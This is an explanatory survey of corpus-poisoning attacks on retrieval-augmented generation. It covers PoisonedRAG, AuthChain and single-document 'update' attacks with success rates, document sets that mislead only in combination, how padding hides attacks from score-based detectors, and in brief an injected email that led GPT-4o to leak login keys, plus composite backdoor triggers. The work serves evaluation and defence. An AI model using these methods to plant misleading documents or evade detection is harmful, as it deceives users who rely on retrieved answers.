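# Document sets that mislead a language model only when read together, and the test that every smaller set must fail

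## How can planted documents mislead a language model?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, which stops at a cutoff date, and its answers sometimes contain made-up facts. With RAG, an operator can update the documents without changing the model. Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use RAG, as do many company assistants that answer from internal files.

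Anyone who can put a document where the system may retrieve it can try to change the system's answer. Researchers call this knowledge poisoning or corpus poisoning. In most published attacks, each planted document states the false answer outright. A set of documents that misleads the model only when it reads all of them together is harder to detect, but the system must still retrieve the documents and pass them to the model.

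### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before any question arrives, the system converts every text in its collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. When the question comes in, the system converts it too. A component called the retriever then ranks the texts by how close their embeddings are to the question's and keeps the top k. In most of the experiments below, k is five.

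For this question, one of the five might be a Wikipedia passage stating that Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019. Another might be about Tim Cook, who became CEO of Apple in 2011, which is a related topic but doesn't help answer the question. The system pastes all five into the prompt (the text the model receives), along with the question and an instruction to answer from the context. The model answers "Sam Altman".

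Let D be the collection, Q the question and E(Q; D) the k texts in D that score highest for Q. The model's answer is LLM(Q, E(Q; D)). An attacker adds a set G of planted documents, which changes D to D ∪ G but leaves the model, the retriever and the question the same. The retrieved texts that the attacker did not write are the background documents, and they usually support the correct answer.

In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, looks over a list of titles and snippets, and decides which pages to open, but it still answers from documents that somebody else wrote.

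### Who can plant a document

The attacker needs write access to one place that the system reads. If the collection comes from Wikipedia, any editor has that access, though another editor may revert the change. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Inside a company, any employee who can edit the wiki has the access needed. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) also lists third-party documents that a company imports into its knowledge base.

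Anyone with a website can try to mislead a language model by publishing false information. In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a blog post that named him the world's best hot-dog-eating tech journalist, citing an event that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews repeated the claim, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. After the story spread, Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a commercial version of the trick. He says one study found that when people ask for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cites a company blog that ranks its own product first in about 44% of cases.

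The hot dog question was an easy target because no other page on the web answered it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers made up a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week. Posts on other topics mostly failed. This may be largely because a made-up concept has no background documents to compete with.

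### Two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted document must meet. The retriever has to rank it among the top k, and when the document is in the model's prompt, the model has to give the wrong answer that the attacker wants (the target answer).

Their comparison attacks show that a text can meet the first condition without meeting the second. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, they tried texts that closely matched the question but contained no false claim. These filled all five places in the prompt but produced the target answer for 3% of questions. False articles written without regard to retrieval filled about half the places and produced the target answer for 69%.

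Retrieval can keep planted text from reaching a language model, but only if the attacker hasn't adapted the text to the retriever. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested unadapted malicious text on 11 standard collections, and natural questions never retrieved it. They also showed that an attacker who adapts the text can get it retrieved almost every time.

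The second condition depends on what other information the model has. According to *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, the outcome depends on how the model weighs a retrieved passage against its own internal knowledge. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) made that knowledge useless by generating small artificial internets about invented people and events, so that a model could answer only from what it found there. They then placed one plausible false article first in the search results. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5 and from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, although the models could still reach thousands of truthful articles. The models hardly searched more than before (GPT-5 went from 6.45 tool calls per question to 6.61) and still reported high confidence. People using the same search interface scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the human sample was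 small and came from only one of the four artificial worlds.

Shah and Ozgur placed the article first themselves, so their experiment tests only the second condition. They also measured lost accuracy, which counts any wrong answer, not just the one the attacker intended.

### False evidence and injected instructions

A planted document can mislead a language model in two ways. It can contain false evidence, such as a statement that Tim Cook took over OpenAI in 2024, which the model then uses like any other statement in its prompt. Or it can contain an instruction telling the model what to output or do, which is called indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the instruction comes from a document rather than the user.

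Planted instructions can do more damage than false evidence, which can only change what the model concludes. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a single planted email led GPT-4o, working in a group of agents, to send out the user's secret login keys in over 80% of trials.

But instructions are also easier to spot. Encyclopedia passages don't normally tell readers what to answer, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions at a high rate with few false alarms. A false statement in ordinary prose lacks this clue and may be individually plausible, meaning that there is no good reason for a reader or filter to reject it when judging it alone. Sets of documents that mislead only together are a form of false evidence, and they can be even harder to spot because no single document needs to contain the false answer.

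### PoisonedRAG: several passages, one claim

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, is an early systematic study of false evidence in RAG. It first appeared in February 2024, and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, published it in August 2025.

The attacker in the study picks questions and a target answer for each, then adds five passages per question to the collection. One part of each passage is meant to get the passage retrieved, and another asserts the target answer in plausible prose. In the harder of two settings, the attacker cannot read the collection, query the model or examine the retriever.

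Zou and colleagues reasoned that if a passage produces the target answer when it is the model's only context, it will probably still do so alongside other texts. So they wrote the passages independently and tested each one alone on a language model. If the model did not give the target answer, they generated a new passage, up to 50 attempts. Two or three attempts were enough on average. The attack uses five passages, but they built each one to produce the target answer without the other four.

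The test of the attack used 100 questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, both based on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, based on web pages. When PaLM 2, a Google model, answered from the top five texts, the attack produced the target answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of questions, respectively. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, so five added texts were a tiny fraction of the total.

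The planted passages made up 96% of the five retrieved passages on Natural Questions and all of them on HotpotQA, so the model received almost no other text. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question, the planted passages made up about a tenth of the context, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. That is a large drop, but still a high rate for such a small share of the text.

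### One document per question

Later attacks no longer relied on planting multiple texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question, on the grounds that this is more feasible and less conspicuous. Work from 2026 shows how effective a single document can be against newer models.

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five such attacks on eight models. They used 100 questions from each of the same three sets, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The model received five texts, at most one of them planted for that question. The table shows how often four of the models produced the target answer, as a percentage of questions, listed for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO in that order.

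| What the planted document does | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the target answer (one PoisonedRAG passage) | 68 / 73 / 61 | 33 / 44 / 25 | 55 / 66 / 40 | 46 / 46 / 30 |
| Backs it with invented expert or institutional citations | 87 / 86 / 81 | 51 / 67 / 38 | 60 / 72 / 57 | 38 / 47 / 29 |
| Presents it as an update that replaces the correct answer | 77 / 85 / 70 | 44 / 57 / 36 | 82 / 91 / 80 | 76 / 91 / 69 |
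| Names the correct answer and explains it away | 89 / 94 / 86 | 55 / 61 / 41 | 69 / 77 / 62 | 44 / 44 / 31 |
| Injects the answer in the style of an instruction | 50 / 57 / 41 | 41 / 59 / 36 | 92 / 99 / 91 | 54 / 57 / 53 |

Newer models are not necessarily safer against these attacks. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against every attack on every question set. GPT-5.5 resisted most of the attacks better than GPT-5.2 did, but a single document posing as an update still misled it on 69% to 91% of questions. That weakness may be hard to remove, because operators want a model using RAG to prefer a newer record to its older memory.

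A second 2026 attack also presents the false answer as an update, with an invented chain of events and a list of authorities that supposedly accept it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO items, across four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The experiment is a poor guide to retrieval from millions of texts, where these rates would probably be lower. The Natural Questions collection in the test held at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, one for each question. Planted documents, including those meant for other questions, filled almost half of the places in the model's prompt.

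How a planted document was written to persuade the model seems to have mattered more than where it ranked in tests on Natural Questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A one-passage version of PoisonedRAG put a planted document first in the ranking 90% of the time but succeeded on only 32% of questions. ToxicRAG put one first only 47% of the time but succeeded on 88%. Lu and colleagues sampled the questions separately for each attack, so the two sets may differ, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

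### What attack success rate measures

The figures above for how often PoisonedRAG and the single-document attacks succeeded are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test questions on which the model gives the target answer:

ASR = (questions on which the model gives the target answer) ÷ (all test questions)

The denominator normally includes questions for which the retriever never picked up a planted document; *GuardRAG* (2026), a paper on a defence, states this rule. ASR therefore mixes the two conditions. If r is the share of questions for which a planted document reaches the prompt, g the rate of target answers among those questions and b the rate among the rest, then ASR = r × g + (1 − r) × b. A rate of 45% could mean that planted documents reached the prompt for half the questions and nearly always worked, or that they reached it for every question and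 worked less than half the time. The first case would call for a change to the retriever, and the second for a change to the model.

The numerator can also be too high, because most studies count a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the response. Even an answer such as "one source names Tim Cook, but this appears to be false" counts as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues checked this method by reading the answers themselves. In the harder setting, their counts were within five percentage points of the automatic ones for all five models they checked.

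Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much wider gap. With one planted PoisonedRAG passage per HotpotQA question, the target answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses from Llama 3. A second language model, acting as judge, found that Llama 3 endorsed the target answer as its own in only 35 responses, and was uncertain about nine more. Perhaps the gap is wider because Llama 3 was given four genuine texts beside the planted one, and so had a conflict to discuss that it would not have had with five planted texts. The target answer also appeared in 17 of 100 responses when no passage was planted. ToxicRAG's rates avoid both problems in principle, because a judge model counts a success only if the response adopts the false claim and the response before the attack did not. Its rates therefore measure something slightly different from those in the table.

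ASR has another limitation for sets of documents, which better scoring of answers can't fix. It shows that the model gave the target answer after several documents were planted, but not which of them caused it. PoisonedRAG's 97% would be the same whether any one of the five passages was enough alone, the model was misled only by repetition, or each passage supplied something the others lacked. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to remove passages and run the model again. Dahal and Xiong did this and found that one PoisonedRAG passage is usually enough.

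## When does a set of documents mislead only as a whole?

France won the 2018 World Cup. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two planted documents that could lead a model to answer "Argentina" instead. According to one, Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and according to the other, the winner of the 2016 Olympic Games also won the 2018 World Cup. The claim that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup appears in neither document, but it follows from the two together.

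Zhang and colleagues describe such a set as "dormant in isolation, toxic upon aggregation". To check whether a set behaves this way, an evaluator must decide how often the whole set has to mislead the model, how often its parts may do so at most, and which parts to test.

### A definition with two thresholds

The question, target answer, model, prompt and background documents are all fixed. For any selection S of the planted documents, let v(S) be the probability that the model endorses the target answer when it receives S and the background documents. This is a probability because the model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. With no planted documents, the probability is v(∅).

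Now choose a high threshold h and a low threshold l. A planted set P is subset-minimal if

v(P) ≥ h, and v(T) ≤ l for every proper subset T of P.

A proper subset is any selection that leaves out at least one document, including the empty selection. Suppose h is 0.7 and l is 0.1. The World Cup pair is then subset-minimal if the model answers "Argentina" in at least 70% of runs with both documents, and in at most 10% of runs with either document alone or with neither.

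With a single threshold of 50%, a pair that worked in 51% of runs would count even if one of its documents worked alone in 49%. A wide gap between h and l rules this out. Some sets will fall in between, such as a pair that always works but includes a document that works alone in 30% of runs. For these sets, it is better to report the rates than to force a classification.

The result can depend on the choice of l. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested fragments of an instruction rather than false evidence. One fragment plus a cue to rebuild the whole instruction still worked in up to 29.3% of the cases where the full attack had succeeded.

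The empty selection matters because models sometimes give the target answer with no planted document in the prompt, as happened in Dahal and Xiong's tests. If v(∅) is above l, no planted set can be subset-minimal for that question.

An evaluator should apply the definition to each question separately. Suppose document A misleads the model on half of the questions and document B misleads it on the other half. On every question, one of the documents is enough by itself. But an evaluator who looked only at averages would see a success rate of 50% for each document and 100% for the pair, and could wrongly conclude that the documents mislead only in combination.

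"Minimal" here means that nothing can be left out of this particular set, not that the set is the smallest possible. Three documents may form a subset-minimal set even if one document written for the purpose could mislead the model alone. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues built such documents for complex questions.

### Earlier versions of the requirement

Other fields have long used sets from which nothing can be left out, and *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several. Reliability engineers look for minimal cut sets, which are groups of components that bring down a system if all of them fail but not if only some do. In Kenneth Rothman's 1976 epidemiological model, each route to a disease is a minimal set of causes that together suffice to produce it. Security analysts map the minimal chains of exploits that lead into a network and have to break every chain,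 since patching one can leave others open. In all these fields, minimal sets can differ in size. A cooling system, for example, might fail because it loses its only power supply or both of its pumps.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this requirement to backdoors rather than documents. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger in the input. The trigger in this paper has several keys, placed in different parts of the prompt, and an explicit design goal was that the backdoor should stay inactive unless all of them were present. With n keys there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete, non-empty combinations, and the researchers trained the model to behave normally on examples of these. In one test with two keys, the full trigger worked every time and the rate of false activations stayed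 below 2.06%. These rates correspond to v(P) and v(T) in the definition above. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a two-part trigger trained in the same way, with harmless output for all three incomplete cases.

Someone who only plants documents can't train the model to ignore incomplete sets. The documents' content has to produce that behaviour by itself, which is probably much harder.

Dahal and Xiong appear to come closest to stating the requirement for documents. In their "split-knowledge attack", a planted passage is supposed to work only in combination with genuine evidence already in the collection. They ran the model with both the planted passage and the genuine evidence, with each but not the other, and with neither, keeping the remaining passages the same. They call a case strict if the target answer appears only when both are present. A strict case follows the same pattern as a subset-minimal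 pair, but the attacker wrote only one half of it. A set of several planted documents has to pass the same test on more combinations.

### Minimal for one model and one background

A set that is subset-minimal for one system may not be for another. Dahal and Xiong tried 311 split-knowledge candidates on three combinations of retriever and model:

| Retriever and model | Target answers | Planted passage sufficient alone | Strict cases |
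|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 (8B) | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama 3 (8B) | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 (70B) | 18 | 14 | 0 |

The candidates were the same each time, but changing the retriever changed the other passages in the prompt, and changing the model affected how the system used those passages. The counts are too small to show which models are more vulnerable to joint effects, but they show that a case that is strict on one system may not be strict on another.

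The surrounding documents matter even when the model stays the same. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true social media posts so that models would accept a rumour. In each feed, they found the post that most raised a model's belief in the rumour when shown alone. Deleting this post left the odds of acceptance, on average, at about a fifteenth of what they were after deleting a random post. But when they inserted the same post into ordinary feeds about the same event, belief rose in some models and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero.

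Whether a set is minimal also depends on which documents count as members. In a strict case, if only the planted passage counts, it is a subset-minimal set of one, because adding it to the genuine evidence misleads the model and the genuine evidence alone does not. If the evaluator also counts the genuine evidence as a member, the set becomes a pair, and both members are needed to mislead the model.

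v(∅) can differ from the result before the attack because planted documents take up places in the prompt that genuine ones would have filled. With five planted passages available per HotpotQA question, Dahal and Xiong found 79 questions on which the attack switched the response to one containing the target answer. When they deleted the planted passages without retrieving replacements, five of the 79 responses still contained the target answer, probably because the model no longer had the genuine passages that had kept it from giving that answer.

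### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

A claim that documents work "only together" could mean any of these:

- No document is sufficient alone: v({d}) ≤ l for every document d.
- Every document is necessary: removing any one breaks the attack, so v(P without d) ≤ l for every d.
- Every proper subset fails, which is the condition for a subset-minimal set.

With two documents, the conditions hardly differ, because removing one document leaves only the other. With three, a set can meet one condition without meeting another, as two invented cases about the CEO of OpenAI show.

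Suppose three planted news reports each name Tim Cook as the CEO. The model follows the background documents when given only one of the reports, but changes its answer when given two or more. No report is enough on its own, but none is necessary either, because any two mislead the model by repeating the same claim.

Suppose that the planted documents are three announcements. In A, dated 3 June, OpenAI appoints Cook as CEO. In B, dated 10 June, OpenAI confirms that Sam Altman is still CEO. In C, OpenAI withdraws its latest announcement about the CEO, saying it was published by mistake. A alone misleads the model. A and B together don't, because B is newer and contradicts A. A and C don't, because A is then the latest announcement and C withdraws it. B and C don't, because neither mentions Cook. But when the model reads all three, C withdraws B, so the model again names Cook. Removing any one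 document from the full set makes the attack fail, so each is necessary, even though A is sufficient alone.

The table compares the two cases with a subset-minimal set of three.

| Planted documents shown | Three news reports | Three announcements | Subset-minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | fails |
| A | fails | works | fails |
| B | fails | fails | fails |
| C | fails | fails | fails |
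| A and B | works | fails | fails |
| A and C | works | fails | fails |
| B and C | works | fails | fails |
| A, B and C | works | works | works |

An evaluator who only tested each document alone would mistake the news reports for a joint attack. The announcements would pass as one if the evaluator only ran the leave-one-out test, which removes one document at a time. For three documents, these two tests and a run on the background alone cover every proper subset. They don't for larger sets. With four documents, for example, every single document and every group of three might fail to mislead the model while some pair succeeds.

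### When the leave-one-out test is enough

There is a shortcut if adding a planted document never makes the attack weaker. Let T be any proper subset of P. At least one document d is missing from T, so T is part of the set that remains when only d is removed. If adding documents never lowers v, then

v(T) ≤ v(P without d) ≤ l.

So if the attack fails whenever one document is removed, it also fails with every smaller set. For ten documents, an evaluator needs to test only the 10 sets of nine instead of all 1,023 smaller sets.

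The three announcements break this rule, since adding B to A weakens the attack. It is less clear how often real documents break it. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of documents of the "Argentina won the Olympics" kind from one to five per question, success on MS MARCO rose from 84% to 97%. The added documents repeated a premise, so it is not surprising that they helped. But Hu and colleagues found that acceptance of rumours was highest for feeds of intermediate length and fell for longer ones. These are averages, and an average can rise even if an extra document weakened the attack on some questions. Passing the leave-one-out test therefore can't by itself show that a set is subset-minimal for a language model, although failing it shows that the set is not.

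### How much two documents depend on each other

For two documents, an evaluator can also calculate the interaction, a number that shows how much the effect of one depends on the other:

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

Here v(AB) is short for v({A, B}). The formula takes what B adds when A is present, v(AB) − v(A), and subtracts what B adds when A is absent, v(B) − v(∅). The four terms match the four contexts that Dahal and Xiong used. Some invented numbers show how it behaves:

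| Pair | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Redundant | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.43 |
| Lopsided | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Accumulating | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

For the joint pair, 0.70 − 0.04 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.63. B adds 66 percentage points to the success rate when A is present and only 3 when it isn't. For the redundant pair, 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.02 = −0.43. B adds 58 points without A but only 15 with it, because A already succeeds 60% of the time by itself. The redundant pair has the higher success rate, so judging by success rate alone would identify the wrong pair as the one that works jointly.

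A subset-minimal pair always has an interaction of at least h − 2l, which is 0.5 with the thresholds used above. A pair can also exceed that value without being subset-minimal. The lopsided pair scores 0.57, even though A alone misleads the model in 35% of runs.

You also can't tell from a positive interaction how the documents work together. In the accumulating pair, each document multiplies the odds of the target answer by seven, whether or not the other is present. The odds are 1:49 with neither document, 1:7 with one and 1:1 with both. The interaction calculated from probabilities is 0.27, even though the documents act independently on the odds. So two unconnected pieces of weak evidence can look like a joint pair.

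With three documents, the corresponding formula is

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅).

If "works" counts as 1 and "fails" as 0, the interaction is 1 for the subset-minimal set in the earlier table, −2 for the three news reports and 2 for the three announcements. The announcements have the highest interaction even though A works alone, so for larger sets, calculating the interaction can't replace checking each smaller set.

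### Why harmless sets can combine into a harmful one

Combining two harmless sets of documents is not always safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this using the capabilities of AI agents rather than documents. The proof needs only three items, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden result f, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule requires both items, but their union yields f. The safe sets are therefore not closed under union.

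In the World Cup example, u₁ and u₂ are the two planted documents and f is the conclusion that Argentina won. Even a filter that never makes a mistake will pass both documents if it checks only whether each one leads to a false answer by itself.

This can happen only because the rule needs two premises. If every rule needed just one, every conclusion would follow, step by step, from a single starting statement. That statement would be in one of the two original sets, so that set would already be unsafe on its own.

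Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known this property of rules with several premises, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into harmful access. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), defines a minimal witness as a set that yields a result, where removing any one member prevents that result. This leave-one-out test is enough in Spera's setting because gaining a capability never takes another away, so every part of a safe set is also safe.

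Language models don't follow such rules reliably. They may reject a premise, fail to draw a conclusion or revise a conclusion after encountering a contradiction. For example, announcement A is harmful alone but harmless when read with announcement B. So for language models, the proof shows that checking documents one by one can't guarantee safety, but an evaluator can't assume that every part of a harmless set is harmless.

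### Plausible documents and ineffective documents

Zhang and colleagues describe their documents as harmless-looking in isolation. This could mean that a document doesn't mislead the model alone, or that it is individually plausible. A document can have either property without the other:

| | Misleads the model alone | Fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A well-written false report that cites credible-looking sources | One believable premise of a longer argument |
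| Not plausible | A passage instructing the model to give the target answer | An obviously false premise |

The claim that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games belongs in the bottom right cell. It doesn't answer the question about the World Cup, so it is unlikely to mislead the model alone. But anyone who checks the document will reject it, because no country wins the Olympic Games as a whole, and Brazil won the men's football tournament that year. A document may even fail to mislead alone because it is so implausible that the model ignores it, so failing alone is little evidence that an attack is subtle.

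An evaluator therefore has to measure the two properties separately. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) reports the attack success rate alongside a score from 0 to 100 for how visible the attack is in each sentence of a document. A sentence gets 45 points for mentioning the target answer, up to 35 more for connecting it to the question, and further points for features such as instructions, unsupported claims of authority and unnatural repetition of keywords.

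The score is useful for comparing known attacks, but a filter couldn't calculate it, because that requires knowing both the correct answer and the target answer. It also measures visible signs of an attack rather than plausibility. The sentence about Argentina and the Olympics would get at least 45 points for containing the word "Argentina", although it doesn't answer the question. A believable false premise that didn't mention the target answer might get no points.

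### Can true documents mislead?

A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. So if a false target answer follows from a set of documents, at least one statement in the set is false. In the World Cup example both statements are false, but one would be enough. For example, Brazil did win the men's Olympic football tournament in 2016. Combined with the false claim that the winner of that tournament also won the 2018 World Cup, this implies that Brazil won the 2018 World Cup.

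A chained set is one whose statements are premises from which the target answer follows. If that answer is false, at least one premise must be false, so a reader who knew all the relevant facts would always find something to reject. For each document to be plausible on its own, the attacker needs a false premise that the reader or filter can't easily check, such as a claim about a small company's internal decisions. But the attacker may not need to write that premise. It could already be in an outdated background document or in the model's memory, in which case every planted document could be true.

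Documents that contain no false premise can still mislead by leaving something out. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and, a few days later, named Emmett Shear as interim CEO. Altman returned within the week. News reports from just before his return were accurate when published, but a model given only those reports could conclude that Shear runs OpenAI.

The model can also make a bad inference. Hu and colleagues describe a feed of posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Some posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack, and later ones reported his death. In all five runs, the model accepted the rumour that Merabet was the first victim. The posts did not establish the order of the deaths, so the model had supplied that premise itself. In fact, the attackers killed Merabet in the street after they had left the magazine's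 offices.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, defines this kind of deception by two conditions. Each piece of evidence must be true (Local Truth), and the evidence as a whole must make the model believe a false explanation more strongly than the true one (the Global Lie). Neither condition covers smaller sets, so a feed would meet both even if one true post was enough to mislead the model and all the others were padding.

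## Why require that every smaller set fail?

The success rate of a whole set of planted documents doesn't show which documents produced the wrong answer. Without that information, an evaluator can misjudge what kind of attack it is, how hard it is to carry out and which defences stop it. Testing every smaller set helps to identify those documents, although it takes many extra runs and an attack can succeed even if a smaller set also works.

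### One document with padding

Suppose an evaluator plants three documents in a model's prompt. Document A claims that Tim Cook became OpenAI's CEO in 2024, B describes how Apple chooses its executives, and C is a short history of OpenAI. With all three, the model answers "Tim Cook" in 80% of runs. If it also does so in 80% of runs with A alone, this is a single-document attack, and B and C add nothing to it.

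It is easy to mistake a set of misleading documents for one that misleads only when read together. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, but Dahal and Xiong found that one of them is nearly always enough to mislead the model.

Padding may also help a little. If A alone succeeds in 50% of runs and all three documents succeed in 80%, B and C strengthen the attack, but it would be wrong to say that the documents mislead only together. This distinction matters to an operator who checks documents one by one, because that check can find the false answer in A. A subset-minimal set may contain no document like A.

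Testing each document alone would show that A misleads the model by itself, but it wouldn't detect a misleading pair padded with unnecessary documents. If an attack needs only two of its five planted documents, each of the five still fails alone, so the evaluator might report that the attack needs all five. The attack would then seem much harder to carry out than it is, because the retriever has to find only two.

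### What did the defence stop?

Padding also distorts tests of defences. A filter that rejects any document naming a new CEO would remove A and stop the attack above. The evaluator might then credit the filter with stopping a joint attack by three documents, when it only caught one false statement that was sufficient alone. The same filter could miss both documents in a pair that identifies a new CEO only when read together.

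An evaluator can also blame a defence unfairly. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores of the five texts in the prompt. If a detector raises an alarm, the system declines to answer. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on clean questions, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%.

On HotpotQA, with one planted PoisonedRAG passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the target answer. With five planted passages, neither caught any of 96. On Natural Questions, the detectors caught 32 and 36 of 64 responses with one passage, and each caught one of 92 with five. A single planted passage probably stands out because it matches the question much better than the genuine texts do, while five have similar scores and make each other harder to spot.

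The experiment showed that repetition can hide an attack from a detector that compares scores. It hardly tested whether these detectors can detect joint attacks, because one passage was still enough in almost every case, even though the attacks used five documents.

A subset-minimal set removes this ambiguity about the attack, but not about the defence. Removing any one member stops the attack, whether the defence detected a false premise or discarded a document at random, so an evaluator still has to record what the defence removed.

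### Every document has to reach the prompt

Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as the probability that the retriever returns every planted document, multiplied by the probability that the model then gives the target answer. An attack that uses a subset-minimal set depends on the first probability, because if any document is missing, the attack succeeds in at most a share l of runs, where l is the low threshold from the definition.

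Suppose the retriever finds each planted document with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If an attack needs all five of its documents, the probability that they all reach the prompt is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. If any one of the five is sufficient alone, the probability that at least one reaches the prompt is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998.

| Planted documents | All arrive | At least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
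| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 99.8% |

The attacker would have to raise each document's probability of appearing in the prompt to about 0.98 to get all five in together 90% of the time.

Real documents about the same question are unlikely to be independent, because wording that suits one will often suit the others. In the extreme case, the retriever finds either all five or none, and both probabilities become 70%. This dependence helps an attacker who needs every document and hurts one who relies on spare copies.

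The pairs that Zhang and colleagues planted show a small effect of this kind. On MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever returned both documents for 95% of questions, one for 3% and neither for 2%. If it had retrieved the two documents independently, at the same average rate, it would have returned both for at most 93.1% of questions and neither for about 0.1%.

More importantly, 95% is far above the 49% in the table. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, all three retrievers returned both documents at least 99% of the time. So an attacker who can write two documents that closely match a question may lose very little by needing both. These results are for pairs, with room for ten documents in the prompt, and larger sets may be retrieved together less often.

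Retrieval is much harder when nobody has adapted the documents to the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a test on questions that need two to four facts from different genuine articles. With ten retrieved texts, the retriever found at least one fact for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. For questions that require an inference, it found all the facts only 8% of the time. An attacker who uses ordinary-looking documents not tailored to the question would face odds closer to these.

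Many systems also process documents before the model reads them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many existing attacks become much weaker when the system splits documents into chunks and ranks the results a second time. Each extra step can drop a member of a minimal set. Splitting can also weaken a single-document attack, because if a long document's argument ends up in several chunks, the attacker again needs several texts to reach the model together.

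### One blocked document stops the set

The same fragility helps a defender. Suppose a filter catches each planted document with probability 0.2, again independently. It stops a set of five documents that are all needed with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, because catching any one is enough. To stop five interchangeable documents, it has to catch them all, which happens with probability 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003.

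The comparison assumes that the filter is equally good at spotting each kind of document, but an attacker splits a claim to make each part harder to spot. If the filter would catch a single complete document half the time, splitting it into five documents that must all get through helps the attacker only if the filter catches each one less than about 13% of the time. With two documents, the limit is about 29%.

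Stopping a set also means only that the model gives the target answer no more often than the low rate l. It might still give a different wrong answer, or decline to answer when the genuine documents contain enough information to answer the question.

### AuthChain: a whole chain in one document

An attacker who can write a convincing argument in one document may have no reason to split it across several. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang and colleagues built AuthChain, an attack that puts such an argument in a single document for questions that connect several facts.

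The paper starts with a failed attack on a question whose correct answer is Kosovo. The attacker plants a document that says Nagorno-Karabakh instead, but the model still answers "Kosovo" because several other retrieved documents mention Kosovo and the model's own knowledge supports the same answer. Copying the question into the planted document also makes the text look unnatural.

An AuthChain document addresses these problems in three ways. It answers the kind of question asked, such as who or where. It includes all the people, places and events in the question and connects them in a chain of evidence, so that it looks more complete than genuine texts that each cover only part of the question. It also claims the support of a suitable institution and gives a recent date, so that the model will favor it over what the model learned in training.

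Chang and colleagues used 100 questions from each question set, planted one such document per question, and tested six models. The table shows the average results. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a small language model, so a lower value means more natural wording.

| | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain: success | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| One PoisonedRAG passage: success | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
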